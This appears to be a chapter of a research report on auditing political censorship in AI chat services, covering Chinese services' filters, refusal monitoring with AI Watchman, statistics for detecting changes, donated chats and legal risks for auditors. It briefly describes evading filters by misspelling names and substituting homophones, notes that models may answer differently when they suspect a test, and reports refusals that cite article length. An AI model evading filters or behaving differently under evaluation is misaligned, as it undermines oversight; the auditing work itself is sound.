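Counting a question as blocked if any attempt was blocked makes the services look stricter than they would to someone who asks once. Baidu-Chat blocked 78 percent of the questions at least once but 42 percent of attempts (504 of 1,200). DeepSeek blocked 37 percent of the questions at least once and 19 percent of attempts.

Input blocks were very consistent. When DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi or Doubao blocked a question at this stage, it did so in all five runs. Output blocks were much less predictable, and only 29 of 349 output-blocked questions, counted across the services, were blocked every time. The likely reason is that an input filter checks the same text in every run, while an output filter checks a newly written answer that may or may not contain a forbidden phrase. (One other figure in the paper doesn't fit. It gives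 Baidu-Chat 396 output blocks on 82 questions, which would mean that at least 68 of them failed every time. The 82 may be a misprint, since Kimi has the same number.)

An auditor can therefore find input blocks by asking each question once or twice, but needs more repeats to find output blocks. The stage at which a question is blocked can also vary between services. DeepSeek usually blocked the leader question at the output stage in all three written forms, while Kimi blocked it at the input stage in simplified Chinese but not in traditional.

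The input filters of Qwen, DeepSeek and Doubao each blocked the same questions in simplified and traditional Chinese, but a largely different set in English. Qwen blocked two questions about disputed sovereignty in English, yet usually answered them in Chinese. English questions are therefore a poor substitute for Chinese ones, even for finding the simplest kind of filter.

Among the questions that DeepSeek did not block at the input stage, it answered 88 percent when it skipped the web search and 22 percent when it completed one. This does not prove that searching caused the blocks, because DeepSeek may have searched more often for the most sensitive questions. An auditor could test this by asking the same questions with search switched on and off.

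The traffic was especially useful where the text on screen was ambiguous. DeepSeek showed no warning when it blocked an input, so the block looked like a refusal written by the model. Doubao also presented its fixed refusal as a normal answer. Baidu-Chat sometimes received a complete response but displayed only a word or two, which a user could mistake for a slow page.

The table does not count refusals or distortions that came from the models themselves. When the researchers asked Qwen in simplified Chinese why Qin Gang, the former foreign minister, had lost his post, one of the five answers described a normal rotation of officials. The other four said that officials had dismissed him and mentioned reports of an affair. No filter acted on any of the five. Doubao's low total is therefore weak evidence that it gives open answers, especially since *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* later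 found high refusal rates for it.

Five services are also a small part of the market. By November 2025, 611 generative AI services and 306 apps had registered with China's internet regulator, according to CEIAS. Ablove and colleagues could only test services that let them open accounts, which probably excluded the most closed ones. Their counts describe one week in March 2025, and all five services had already changed since January.

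### What downloadable weights add

When a company publishes the weights of the model behind its chat service, an auditor can run the model without the service's other layers. If the model answers a question that the service blocks, one of those layers is probably the cause. If both refuse, the model's training is enough to explain the refusal, although the service may also filter the question.

*R1dacted* used this approach to show that DeepSeek's R1 refuses sensitive questions even when it runs outside the company's service. The error message that Qiu and colleagues reported suggests that DeepSeek's API also had a filter, so neither result alone would have fully described DeepSeek's censorship.

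With downloadable weights, an auditor can also repeat a question thousands of times without reaching a usage limit, and the version never changes. No company records the questions, so this is the safest way to test subjects that could get someone into trouble.

But testing a downloaded model cannot show what the public receives. The company may run a newer or compressed version on its website, and a test of the downloaded copy would miss every block in the table above. Researchers who reach a model through another company's servers have even less control. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* used OpenRouter, an intermediary that sells access to many models, and could not fully separate filtering in the weights from filtering in the service.

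Auditors can learn the most by putting the same questions, on the same days, to the chat window, the API and, where they exist, the downloadable weights. In the chat window, the auditor should save both the screen and the network traffic. The software also has to wait until each answer is complete. *FORGETMENOT* (2026), a privacy audit of chat apps, had to check Gemini's answers repeatedly until two readings matched, because reading too early would have captured only part of the answer. A political auditor could mistake a partial answer for an output block.

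### Location and account as separate vantage points

Ablove and colleagues checked whether location mattered by repeating their tests on public Wi-Fi in Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan in February 2025. The services worked the same way in all three places, and four of them consistently applied input blocks to the same questions. Baidu-Chat was less consistent, but in every location it blocked 14 questions before searching.

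This is good evidence that the main results were not specific to one American university's network. None of the tests took place in mainland China, so they don't show whether the results hold there. A researcher with a foreign phone number may also have a different type of account from most residents, whose numbers are tied to identity cards.

In May 2013, Citizen Lab's researchers found that an American WeChat account lost messages containing "Falun Gong" on a Chinese network but not on an American one. By 2016, WeChat applied its filter according to the phone number that a user had first registered with. An account registered with a mainland Chinese number remained censored in Canada, even if its owner later linked it to a foreign number. WeChat's built-in browser also blocked 41 websites for mainland accounts only. Researchers would have learned almost nothing about these account-based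 rules by using a VPN to change their network location.

Auditors of chat services could separate the effect of the account's registration from that of the network by testing a mainland account and a foreign account, each on a mainland network and on a network abroad. If answers change with the account but not the network, the company is filtering by registration. All four tests should use the same language, because people in different places often write in different languages, which could also change the answers.

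Larger studies do not always separate the effects of location and language. Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *There is No War in Ba Sing Se*, collected more than 700,000 replies from 15 models, using 12 locations and 13 languages. They report relative differences of up to 60 percent in moderation rates between locations. Their abstract gives the example of evasive replies in 14.3 percent of German contexts and 24.9 percent of Zulu contexts, but language could explain that difference as easily as location.

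A chat service may monitor accounts even if their users never see anything blocked. For Citizen Lab's *We Chat, They Watch* (2020), researchers created three sensitive documents that nobody had sent on WeChat before. They sent each one first in a group of Canadian accounts, where it arrived normally, and then in a group that included a mainland Chinese account, where WeChat blocked it immediately. In other tests before and during the experiment, WeChat blocked none of more than 100 new documents the first time they were sent. WeChat must therefore have analysed the three documents when they were sent between the Canadian accounts.

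WeChat also used the results to censor mainland users, so the researchers' test files became part of the system they were studying. A chatbot company could similarly use an auditor's questions to improve its filters. The WeChat researchers kept the number of files small and spread the tests over three days, partly because WeChat had suspended test accounts before.

### Conversations that users donate

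Researchers can also study the answers that people have already received. ChatGPT lets users export their history, and several teams have asked people to donate theirs. For *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), 300 people recruited online used their right of access under European data protection law to obtain their records, then uploaded them to the researchers' website. That project studied how people use ChatGPT, and the other donation studies described here also examined use or privacy rather than political filtering.

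Donated chats come from real accounts with their usual settings, and they may contain questions researchers would not have thought to ask. The audit also does not require anyone to send new questions. But donors ask different things in different words, usually once, and most chats have nothing to do with politics. An exported file may also leave out an answer that a filter removed from the screen. Donations are therefore better for finding possible cases of filtering than for estimating how often a service filters. Auditors can then test those cases on their own accounts.

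Chat histories can expose a lot of private information. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, examined histories from paid volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, and found personal information in 34.5 percent of 1.24 million messages. They removed messages in which people stated their age, gender or similar details, and asked a language model to guess these facts from the rest.

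The model's guesses scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age group, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The first 5 percent of a person's history contained most of the clues to country and gender. But the model mistook half of the women for men and did not correctly identify anyone aged 45 or over. Guessing someone's country is also much easier than finding their name. Even so, the results show that deleting obvious personal details does not make a long chat history anonymous.

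Donors' privacy also depends on when identifying details are deleted. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), which draws on the same donations, reports that software removed these details as soon as the files arrived, so the researchers' system still received the original text first. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) used a commercial intermediary, so its researchers never had access to donors' direct identifiers, but donors had to trust another company.

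### Which safeguards fit

The chat company poses the greatest risk to a volunteer, because it can connect a sensitive question to an account and perhaps to an identity card. Ablove and colleagues found that Doubao sent conversation numbers to a server in China along with the user's country and IP address. Kimi and DeepSeek sent user identifiers to a monitoring service linked to ByteDance. Some of OONI's protections, such as anonymous credentials, would help little here because they could hide a volunteer's identity from the auditor but not from the chat company.

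| Approach | What it can show | What the company learns about volunteers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts owned by researchers | All layers, for that type of account | Nothing | Residents may get different answers |
| Fixed harmless prompts on volunteers' accounts | Whether residents encounter the same filters | The prompts, and perhaps that they belong to an audit | Covers few sensitive subjects |
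| Donation of past chats | Answers that people really received | Perhaps that the person exported their data | Exposes private matters to researchers |

Researchers should run most tests from their own accounts, which let them ask about banned subjects without involving a volunteer. Wang and colleagues created new accounts for their study, turned off memory and sent no more than 150 questions in three hours. However, an account that requires a mainland identity card must be registered to a real person. Borrowing or buying one would shift the danger to its registered owner, who might know nothing about the audit.

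Volunteers are most useful for checking whether residents get the same treatment, and a few harmless prompts may be enough for that. Encore became much less informative when its researchers limited it to Facebook, Twitter and YouTube, but chat services sometimes block ordinary questions. DeepSeek blocked "Who is the leader of China?" in at least four of five runs in each written form. If the true rate is 80 percent and attempts are independent, two attempts have a 96 percent chance of producing at least one block. A volunteer could ask this question without showing any interest in protest or a banned group.

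Someone who knows the country still has to judge whether a prompt is harmless. A question that is safe for most people may be dangerous for an activist whom the police already watch, and the company may still have noticed a question that produced no error message. Volunteers should read every prompt beforehand and be free to skip any. They should also use a new chat with memory turned off, so that the answer is less likely to contain details from their private conversations.

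Removing personal data on the volunteer's device is better than removing it after upload, and should be standard for any text that leaves the device. The software could delete names, numbers and account details, then show the volunteer exactly what it will send. This is fairly easy with fixed prompts, because the researchers already know the question and need only the answer, the date and the type of account. It is much harder with a full chat history, as Zaman and Garimella's results show. Removing data on the device also doesn't affect the copy that the company keeps.

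Auditors should therefore accept only individual conversations that the donor has chosen and reread. In *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026), students who donated their complete chat histories were told before exporting anything that confidentiality could be breached and that they could withdraw at any time. A political audit would have to explain more, including who will read the chats, whether a court could demand them and when publication of the results will make withdrawal impossible. Chats may also describe relatives or colleagues who never agreed to take part.

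Zaman and Garimella paid donors more than the local minimum wage. This is fair for their time, but it could also persuade someone to donate a conversation they would otherwise have kept private. A project can reduce this pressure by paying volunteers in full even if they review their chats and decide to donate none.

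## Audits repeated over time

When Ablove and colleagues tested five Chinese chat services in March 2025, all five had changed since January. An auditor who wants to know when a service changes, and on which subjects, has to keep asking the same questions. But a model's answers also vary by chance, so a long series of audits will contain many differences that don't reflect a change in the service.

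### AI Watchman

*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* describes AI Watchman, a system that tracks refusals on social and political subjects. Its developers took 401 topics from the Pew Research Center and added 20 that earlier research had found heavily censored on the Chinese web. They grouped the 421 topics into 52 categories and matched them to 3,121 English Wikipedia articles. They used a fixed version of each article so that later edits could not affect the results, and machine-translated the articles into Chinese.

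The system sends the words "repeat after me:" followed by an article. It counts the reply as a refusal if it is an error message or contains a phrase such as "I can't repeat". Because the request includes the whole text, a model doesn't need to know anything about the subject to comply. But few people ask a chatbot to copy out an encyclopedia article, so the refusal rates are weak evidence about ordinary conversations.

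AI Watchman sent the articles to GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek through their APIs every two weeks, since each round took about ten days. It also ran them weekly through OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a separate classifier that flags harmful text. These were the average refusal or flagging rates in the summer of 2025:

| System | All articles | Sensitive topics in China |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.2% | 0.4% |
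| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | 2.4% | 5.2% |
| DeepSeek, English | 2.5% | 31.4% |
| DeepSeek, Chinese | 2.7% | 30.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 4.9% |

The overall figure for GPT-4.1 is hard to reconcile with the results of its individual rounds, which were 3.6, 4.8 and 5.1 percent.

Many of GPT-4.1's refusals may have had nothing to do with politics. In its first round, 103 of its 166 refusals cited the length of the article. From 15 August, the researchers cut articles refused for length to 19,000 characters, about the median, and tried again. After this change, about 70 percent of GPT-4.1's refusals still cited length. Length is a doubtful explanation, because the model refused an article on the persecution of Uyghurs as too long but repeated longer articles more than 380 times. Auditors could test whether length causes refusals by pairing each political article with an uncontroversial one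 of the same length.

AI Watchman appears to still be running. In August 2026, one of its developers, Danaé Metaxa, described it as running every week (Metaxa and Engler (2026), in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*). But the findings cited there all date from August and September 2025. Penn MEDIATED, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, reports on its news page, *A MEDIATED Feed*, that it has given AI Watchman a grant and is building a larger monitoring system with partners at Princeton.

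### Israel and abortion in late summer 2025

AI Watchman recorded two notable increases in refusal rates. Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, during ceasefire negotiations over Gaza, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for articles on Israel's global image rose from 20 to 60 percent. On 2 September, while Texas legislators were considering a bill against abortion medication, GPT-5's refusal rate for abortion rose from 0 to 20 percent. Metaxa and Engler report that GPT-5's rate returned to its earlier level a week later. GPT-4.1's rate for abortion reached 30 percent at about that time.

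These percentages come from very few articles. The researchers chose about ten for each topic, so GPT-5's increase consisted of two articles, "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion". Refusals for Israel rose from two to six at most. The starting figure for Israel is also uncertain because the round of 18 August was incomplete, covering only 2,650 of the 3,774 entries in a full round (some articles belong to more than one topic).

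The researchers investigated the abortion result by sending four articles to GPT-4.1 another 100 times each:

| Article | Earlier result | Explicit refusals in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| History of abortion | Regularly refused | 100 |
| Abortion | Newly refused | 88 |
| Anti-abortion movements | Never refused | 75 |
| Skilled worker (control) | Never refused | 0 |

The retest shows that the refusals of the first two articles were not just chance. It is weaker evidence that GPT-4.1 had changed, because nobody had repeated the requests 100 times in August. The third article adds a little evidence of a change, since if GPT-4.1 had always refused it 75 percent of the time, the chance of no refusals in two earlier rounds would be 0.25², or about 6 percent. The researchers concluded that refusals on abortion had probably increased, which seems reasonable for GPT-4.1. They didn't report a similar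 retest for Israel.

Even a real increase would not show that OpenAI was responding to politics. AI Watchman dates each response by the day its batch finished, so some answers may have been generated several days before their recorded date. GPT-5's new refusals are dated 2 September, the day before the Texas bill passed. OpenAI could have been reacting to the debate over the bill, but it could also have made an unrelated change to its rules on medical advice. The reasons given in GPT-5's refusals, which mentioned dosages and dangerous procedures, fit both explanations equally well.

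The Israel result has similar problems. Neither GPT-5 nor the moderation endpoint refused or flagged more articles about Israel. The researchers suggest that OpenAI may have been testing a policy on one model, but a fault affecting only GPT-4.1 would produce the same pattern. With 421 topics, many of them constantly in the news, someone who looks for a recent event to explain an increase will usually find one.

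Metaxa and Engler accept that the data "cannot prove a definitive causal link". Penn MEDIATED's *LLM Civic Discourse Convening Topic Primer* goes further and claims that monitoring "has demonstrated" that companies make unannounced moderation choices on political topics, but AI Watchman's results do not support this. A better test would be to name the event and the affected topics in advance, then compare the results for those topics with results for similar topics and from weeks when nothing happened.

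### How many false alarms to expect

Suppose an auditor tests each of the 52 categories for a change after every round, with 26 rounds a year. At the usual 5 percent significance level, the number of false alarms for a model that never changes could reach:

52 categories × 26 rounds × 0.05 = 67.6

That is more than one a week for each model. Testing each of the 421 topics separately, the level at which the Israel result appeared, could produce about 547.

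Real changes are hard to detect when refusals are few. A category contains 60 articles on average. If refusals in a category of that size rise from one to three, the rate triples, but an ordinary significance test gives p = 0.62. A difference at least this large would appear more than half the time even if the underlying rate had not changed.

A paired comparison, which compares each article's results across the two rounds, makes better use of the data than comparing overall rates. The auditor counts only the articles whose result changed. If two changed from answered to refused and none changed the other way, the evidence is still weak. Even if changes in either direction were equally likely, two changes would go the same way half the time (p = 0.5, two-sided).

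DeepSeek's English results show how this mistake can happen. Its refusal rate rose from 2.54 percent on 14 August to 4.66 percent on 29 August, a highly significant increase by an ordinary test (p < 0.001). But the later round contained only 1,480 entries. Across all the rounds, DeepSeek was inconsistent on just seven English articles, so it cannot have started refusing many new ones. Most of the missing entries must have been ones it answered. A paired comparison would have left them out of both rounds and avoided the false alarm.

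A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but can also hide real changes. The table applies the coin-toss test to 1,352 comparisons a year:

| Threshold | Most false alarms expected per model per year | Newly refused articles needed, if none change back |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 68 | 6 |
| 1% | 14 | 8 |
| 0.1% | 1.4 | 11 |
| 0.0037% (5% ÷ 1,352) | 0.05 | 16 |

The abortion category has only ten articles, so even if a model suddenly refused all ten, the result would miss the 0.1 percent threshold. The calculation also treats articles as independent. Articles on one subject may well change together, so the real number of false alarms could be higher. Auditors can check this by running two identical rounds on the same day and counting the differences.

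It is therefore better to start with a lenient threshold and immediately retest whatever crosses it. If all 68 false alarms were independently retested at a 1 percent threshold, fewer than one would remain on average. The retest should include unrelated articles as controls, as the abortion retest did, and compare the new answers with repeated answers collected before monitoring began.

Retesting a single category is also much cheaper than repeating everything. AI Watchman's developers estimated that weekly runs for a year, with one answer per article, would cost $11,180 to $14,300 in API fees. Metaxa and Engler recommend repeating each prompt 15 to 25 times, which would raise the cost to roughly $168,000 to $358,000. Retesting a category of 60 articles 20 times takes 1,200 requests, about a third of a normal round, and would cost between $50 and $80 for GPT-5.

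### Changes that companies do not announce

Newer studies have found changes in chat services that an ordinary user would probably miss. Vasilyev (2026), in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, questioned five chatbot configurations through their chat windows twice a day for 30 days, from 13 September to 12 October 2026. Each had to score 40 actions by US presidents from −5 to +5 and 15 hypothetical reforms from 1 to 5. Three of the services changed during the month:

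- Claude Sonnet 5 usually gave January 2026 as the end of its training data. On six days it said August 2026, and its scores changed on exactly those days.
- Mistral's chat interface changed in the middle of the month, and its scores stayed different until the end.
- Claude Opus 5 gave markedly more neutral answers on five days in the week before Anthropic released Opus 5.5.

A monthly audit could easily have missed the Sonnet result, because the change lasted less than a week. Vasilyev found it partly by asking the Claude models every day for the current date and when their training data ended. A sudden change in a model's answers to such questions is a useful warning that the model may have changed, although the answers don't reliably identify its version.

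Vasilyev's two daily runs also separated chance variation from longer-term change. For Claude and Gemini, two identical requests on the same day produced scores 0.27 to 0.39 points apart on average. Across all five configurations, the gap was 0.08 to 0.20 points larger between requests made on consecutive days. Vasilyev attributes most of this increase to the order of the items, which changed daily. Over the next 24 days, the gap grew by only 0.06 to 0.14 points, except for Mistral. An auditor who shuffles the questions between rounds could therefore mistake the effect of the new order for a change in the model.

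In a longer study, *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) sent more than 12,000 questions to 12 models from July to November 2024, most of them almost every day. They found sudden, lasting shifts in the answers on 3 September, 24 September and 2 October. The October shift appeared only in GPT-4o and matched a known update. The other two had no clear explanation.

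The September 3 shift affected several OpenAI and Anthropic models. Both companies might have changed their models that day, or Cen and colleagues might have changed their own software. They were querying fixed versions of two Claude models, which should not have changed. The Perplexity model in the study also switched versions that day, which would probably have required an edit to the software. Cen and colleagues don't discuss the software explanation, and the fact that the Gemini model was unaffected is some evidence against it.

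Over longer periods, new releases seem to account for much of the change. Vasilyev reports that Nogueira and colleagues questioned ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude weekly for 36 weeks and found more hedging and a small shift to the right that often coincided with new releases. SpeechMap compares successive releases directly. Its April 2025 results showed OpenAI's models becoming less likely to answer political prompts over time, although GPT-4.1 was slightly more open than its recent predecessors (dev.ua, 2025).

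### What to keep fixed and what to record

An auditor should keep the exact wording, order and language of the questions the same in every round, along with the number of repeats and settings such as temperature, reasoning effort, web search and maximum answer length. A poorly chosen setting can hide changes even if it never varies. Cen and colleagues, for example, cut answers off after 128 tokens to save money. Models with web search often used those tokens to summarise the question, which made their answers look more alike than they were.

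Labelling rules are harder to keep fixed because models refuse in new ways. AI Watchman collected each model's refusal phrases from a reading of its first round of replies, and GPT-5 needed an almost entirely new list. It did not count replies as refusals if they summarised, cut or replaced an article. DeepSeek, for example, answered a request to repeat text about Taiwan with a statement that Taiwan is an "inalienable part of China". GPT-5's low refusal rate may therefore partly reflect a move to less direct refusals, which OpenAI had described as its aim.

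For a repeat-after-me test, software could also compare the reply with the original text, which would catch missing or replaced passages whatever the wording. When auditors change a rule, they should relabel their stored answers, publish both sets of results and mark the date of the change on every chart. For example, GPT-4.1's results from before and after 15 August are not directly comparable because AI Watchman introduced a new rule for long articles.

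For every answer, the auditor should record:

- the model version the service reports, and any change in what the model says about its training data
- the times when the request began and ended
- the product, the subscription and the settings
- the account's country, the location of the connection and the language
- the full reply, including error messages and cut-off answers
- the version of the auditor's own software and labelling rules

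An audit should also record requests that failed or never ran, because leaving them out distorted DeepSeek's measured refusal rate. Censored Planet could test 96 percent of its networks again from one week to the next, and a model audit should publish the percentage of its questions that it could repeat from one round to the next.

A reference system that does not change can help auditors find their own mistakes. OpenAI's moderation endpoint flagged 89 or 90 entries in every complete round from June to September 2025, which suggests that AI Watchman's handling of the articles was stable. A downloaded model with fixed settings could serve the same purpose, since a sudden shift in its answers would probably be caused by the auditor's software.

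Companies also retire models, which makes old tests impossible to repeat. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) compares February 2026 conversations with xAI's Grok 3 to July conversations with Grok 4.3. Grok 3 rarely took a position on abortion at first. When the user pressed it a second time, it took one with 56 percent of strongly liberal users and 68 percent of moderately liberal ones. Researchers can no longer query Grok 3, so they cannot check this result with more repeats or new questions.

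When a company replaces a model, auditors should test the old and new versions side by side for several rounds while both are available, to measure how much of a change in results comes from the new model. AI Watchman's chart of an imitation ChatGPT switches from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 in August 2025, so the fall in refusals at that point reflects the new model and not a new policy for the old one. Where a company publishes a model's weights, auditors should keep a copy.

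### Old questions and new events

A fixed list of questions becomes less relevant as politics changes, but replacing the questions makes it impossible to follow a trend. Two days after Joe Biden left the presidential race on 21 July 2024, Cen and colleagues added Kamala Harris to their questions. They kept asking about Biden so that the earlier series could continue.

They also divided their questions into three groups. Questions in the first group, such as those about a candidate's record before 2024, should have had stable answers throughout the campaign. Answers in the second group could change with the news. The third group contained general knowledge and mathematics questions unrelated to the election. If answers change in all three groups, the company has probably updated the whole model. If only the answers to news questions change, the model may simply have found new information.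 Changes only in the answers to stable political questions are the most interesting for an audit of political filtering.

An auditor could keep one core list of questions that stays the same for years and a second list for new events. A newly arrested dissident could be added to the second list within hours, together with a matched person whom nobody has reason to censor. Results from the two lists should stay separate, because a list that grows mainly after crackdowns would raise the overall refusal rate even if no model changed. Questions could move to the core list once they have their own baseline.

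Even a core list can become outdated. GPT-5 refused to repeat some Wikipedia articles because it could not verify recent claims about real people. A later model may repeat those articles because it learned about the events in training. Refusals would then fall even if the company's policy had not changed, so auditors should track articles about recent events separately from historical ones.

### Published and reserved questions

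Companies can react to an audit once they know its questions. They might correct a fault the audit revealed, as xAI did after SpeechMap's results, or train a model to answer only the published questions. Web pages that discuss the audit can also end up in training data, even if nobody intends to influence the results. In each case, the score on the published questions may improve much more than the answers other people receive.

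The reasoning of recent models sometimes includes statements that a prompt may be part of a test, and the models' answers may differ as a result. Auditors should therefore word political questions as ordinary users would.

Keeping every question secret would make an audit harder for outsiders to check. AI Watchman publishes its articles, code and results, and Cen et al. and Vasilyev also released their data, so outsiders can look for mistakes and test other explanations. For example, DeepSeek's apparent jump in refusals is easy to explain because AI Watchman published the number of entries in each round. If the questions were secret, a company accused of censorship could reasonably object that it could not check the charge.

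A sensible compromise is to publish most of the questions and withhold the rest. The auditor should write them all under the same rules and then choose at random which to withhold, so that the two sets can be compared fairly. Each set also has to be large enough to measure the difference. Suppose a model refuses 30 percent of both sets before publication, and a year later refuses 10 percent of the published questions and 25 percent of the unpublished ones. Refusals have fallen by 5 percentage points in general, and the further 15-point fall on the published questions is probably a reaction to their publication.

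The company receives the reserved questions whenever an auditor puts them to its service, so they do not stay secret from it for long. Auditors should therefore use them rarely, perhaps twice a year, and from accounts they do not use for the public list. Auditors do not have this problem with models whose weights they can download.

Auditors can also make a reserved list of questions easier to trust. Before the first test, they can publish a cryptographic hash of the list, a short code that would no longer match if they later changed a question. An independent reviewer could inspect the questions while the list is still private. After each test, the auditors could publish some of the questions with the full answers, so that outsiders can eventually check the evidence, and write new questions to replace them.

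Auditors of political filtering should keep most of their questions public and hold the rest in reserve. If a company responds to the published questions by answering accurately about a massacre or an imprisoned journalist, its users benefit even if the company only wanted a better score. Auditors can then use the reserved questions to check whether the improvement extends to unpublished subjects.

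## Legal risks for people who audit language models

Several practices that make an audit more reliable, such as automating questions in the chat window and using separate accounts for reserved questions, can break a provider's terms of service. Most chat services require an account, and users accept a contract when they open one, whereas someone who tests whether a network blocks a news site usually has no contract with the site.

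### What providers' terms forbid

OpenAI's consumer terms in 2025 prohibited users from extracting output automatically or bypassing usage limits or safety measures, and required accurate registration details. Anthropic's consumer terms banned bots and scripts except through its API or with permission. Under terms like these, an auditor would need permission to use software that types questions into the chat window, the method Ablove and colleagues used with five Chinese services. APIs allow automated questions but miss some of the layers that the public encounters. Companies often revise their terms, so auditors should save a dated copy of each version that applies to their tests.

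The Oversight Board notes that the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI also forbid users to break local law. In a country that punishes criticism of its ruler, requesting a flyer that criticizes the ruler may therefore breach the contract as well as the law, even if the company does not object to political satire.

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) reported in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had each already suspended accounts during public interest research. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers, so it is unclear whether political questions led to any of the suspensions. In one case, Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who had shown that its image generator reproduced copyrighted material. The artist lost hundreds of dollars in fees, and bans on credit cards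 and email addresses made it hard to open new accounts. Longpre and colleagues spoke only to people who had gone ahead with such research, so they may have underestimated how many others the companies' terms had deterred.

A company can also sue. In 2023 X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that had collected posts from the platform for its reports. A federal judge dismissed the case in March 2024, concluding that X wanted to punish the group for its speech. In a dispute between LinkedIn and the data company hiQ Labs, however, a court found in 2022 that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's terms by scraping profiles and by using contractors with false identities. Neither case concerned a chat service, but the second shows that using false accounts can weaken a defence.

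### Computer-misuse and copy-protection law

The main US law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding the access one has. Prosecutors can bring charges under it, and companies can sue. In *Sandvig v. Barr*, researchers who wanted to test hiring websites for discrimination by creating false profiles asked a court whether this would be a crime. The court held in March 2020 that breaking a website's terms of service does not, on its own, violate the Act.

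The Supreme Court interpreted the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police officer had searched a licence-plate database for money. The Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to use the database, although not for that purpose. It compared access to a gate that is either up or down, but did not decide whether a contract can close the gate or only a technical barrier can.

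An auditor who asks ordinary questions from a valid account therefore has a fairly strong defence in the United States. The defence is weaker if the company has closed the account and told the auditor to stop, because opening another account under a new name could count as bypassing a block on access.

The Department of Justice said in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. But the policy defines such research as work on a "security flaw or vulnerability", which does not include political filtering, such as an answer that leaves out a massacre. Ilona Cohen of HackerOne, a company that connects businesses with outside security testers, says in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". The policy also does not prevent a company from suing.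 Longpre and colleagues point out that OpenAI, in its dispute with the *New York Times*, described the newspaper's tests of its models as hacking.

Tests that defeat a filter carry more legal risk than plain questions. The Oversight Board made direct requests and did not try to get around safety measures. After their main tests, Ablove and colleagues misspelled sensitive names, replaced Chinese characters with others that sound the same, and told models to use substitute words in their answers. These methods got past the input and output filters for every blocked question. They are useful for finding the words that trigger a filter, but a provider could argue that the researchers had bypassed a protective measure. Auditors should keep such tests separate from the main audit and get specific legal advice on them.

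Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits people from circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. In 2023 Jonathan Weiss petitioned for an exemption for research on bias in generative AI. The Librarian of Congress rejected it in October 2024 on the advice of the Copyright Office, which concluded that the obstacles researchers described came from companies' control of their platforms rather than from Section 1201. Researchers still have no explicit exemption, but this reasoning suggests that the law is a smaller problem for them than account suspensions. The next regular round of exemptions is due in 2027.

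The position elsewhere varies:

- **European Union:** A 2013 directive requires member states to criminalise intentional access without right when someone infringes a security measure, at least in cases that are not minor. An ordinary question from one's own account should not qualify. National laws may go further.
- **United Kingdom:** Under the Computer Misuse Act 1990, knowingly gaining unauthorised access is enough, with no need to break a security measure. The Act has no general defence for research. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, proposed one for people who find and report vulnerabilities, which would not obviously cover political audits.
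- **Russia:** Article 272 of the Criminal Code punishes unlawful access to legally protected computer information if it leads to copying, among other consequences. Saving an answer that a service has sent to its user is hard to describe as unlawful access, but an auditor who defeats a filter and copies the result has less protection.

How courts in any of these places would treat a reworded prompt is largely untested.

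### Prompts that could break speech laws

An auditor might break a speech law by typing a prompt, receiving the answer or publishing either one. The Oversight Board cites a UNESCO count of 160 countries that still criminalize defamation, although many do not actively enforce their laws against insulting the authorities.

Thailand enforces its lèse-majesté law, Section 112 of the Criminal Code, which sets a sentence of three to fifteen years for anyone who defames, insults or threatens the king, the queen, the heir or the regent. The Computer Crime Act separately punishes people who enter data into a computer system if the data constitute an offence against national security, a category that includes Section 112. This wording could cover an insulting prompt even if no other person reads it, though no court appears to have ruled on this.

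A neutral question about the monarchy should be safer than the Board's request for a flyer criticising the king, but Thai police have brought cases on very little evidence. In 2016 they charged Patnaree Chankij, an activist's mother, over a one-word reply in a private Facebook conversation. A court acquitted her in 2020. The user may be at risk even if the model refuses. Gemini 3 Pro declined the Board's request and cited Thailand's lèse-majesté laws, but a refused request could still remain in the user's chat history and on the company's servers.

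Neither Thai law clearly punishes someone for receiving an insulting answer. Publishing one is much more dangerous, even from abroad, since Section 112 also applies to acts outside Thailand. Joe Gordon, a Thai-born American, went to prison in 2011 for posting translated extracts from a banned royal biography while living in Colorado. In April 2025 the police arrested Paul Chambers, an American political scientist working in Thailand, over a webinar description on a Singaporean institute's website. Chambers denied writing it, and prosecutors dropped the case the following month.

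Since 1 September 2025, people in Russia who deliberately search for "extremist" material online have faced a fine of 3,000 to 5,000 roubles. The law mainly covers items on a Justice Ministry list with thousands of entries. In the first widely reported case, the police accused a young man in the Sverdlovsk region of looking up Ukrainian military units on his phone. A question to a chatbot with web search might count as a search, while a question to a model without it is harder to fit into the law, but both points appear to be untested.

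Because the Russian law depends on intent, informed consent can create evidence against volunteers. A volunteer who has read and approved a list of banned titles has left evidence of knowing what they were. Encore makes a weaker version of this argument about deniability. The risk is a reason to keep such titles off volunteers' lists, rather than to hide them from volunteers.

Publication again carries heavier penalties. Russian law punishes distributing extremist material, and spreading "false information" about the army can bring up to 15 years in prison in the most serious cases. An audit report that quotes a model's answer about the war in Ukraine could fall under that law, even though the model wrote the answer.

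### Data protection for donated chats

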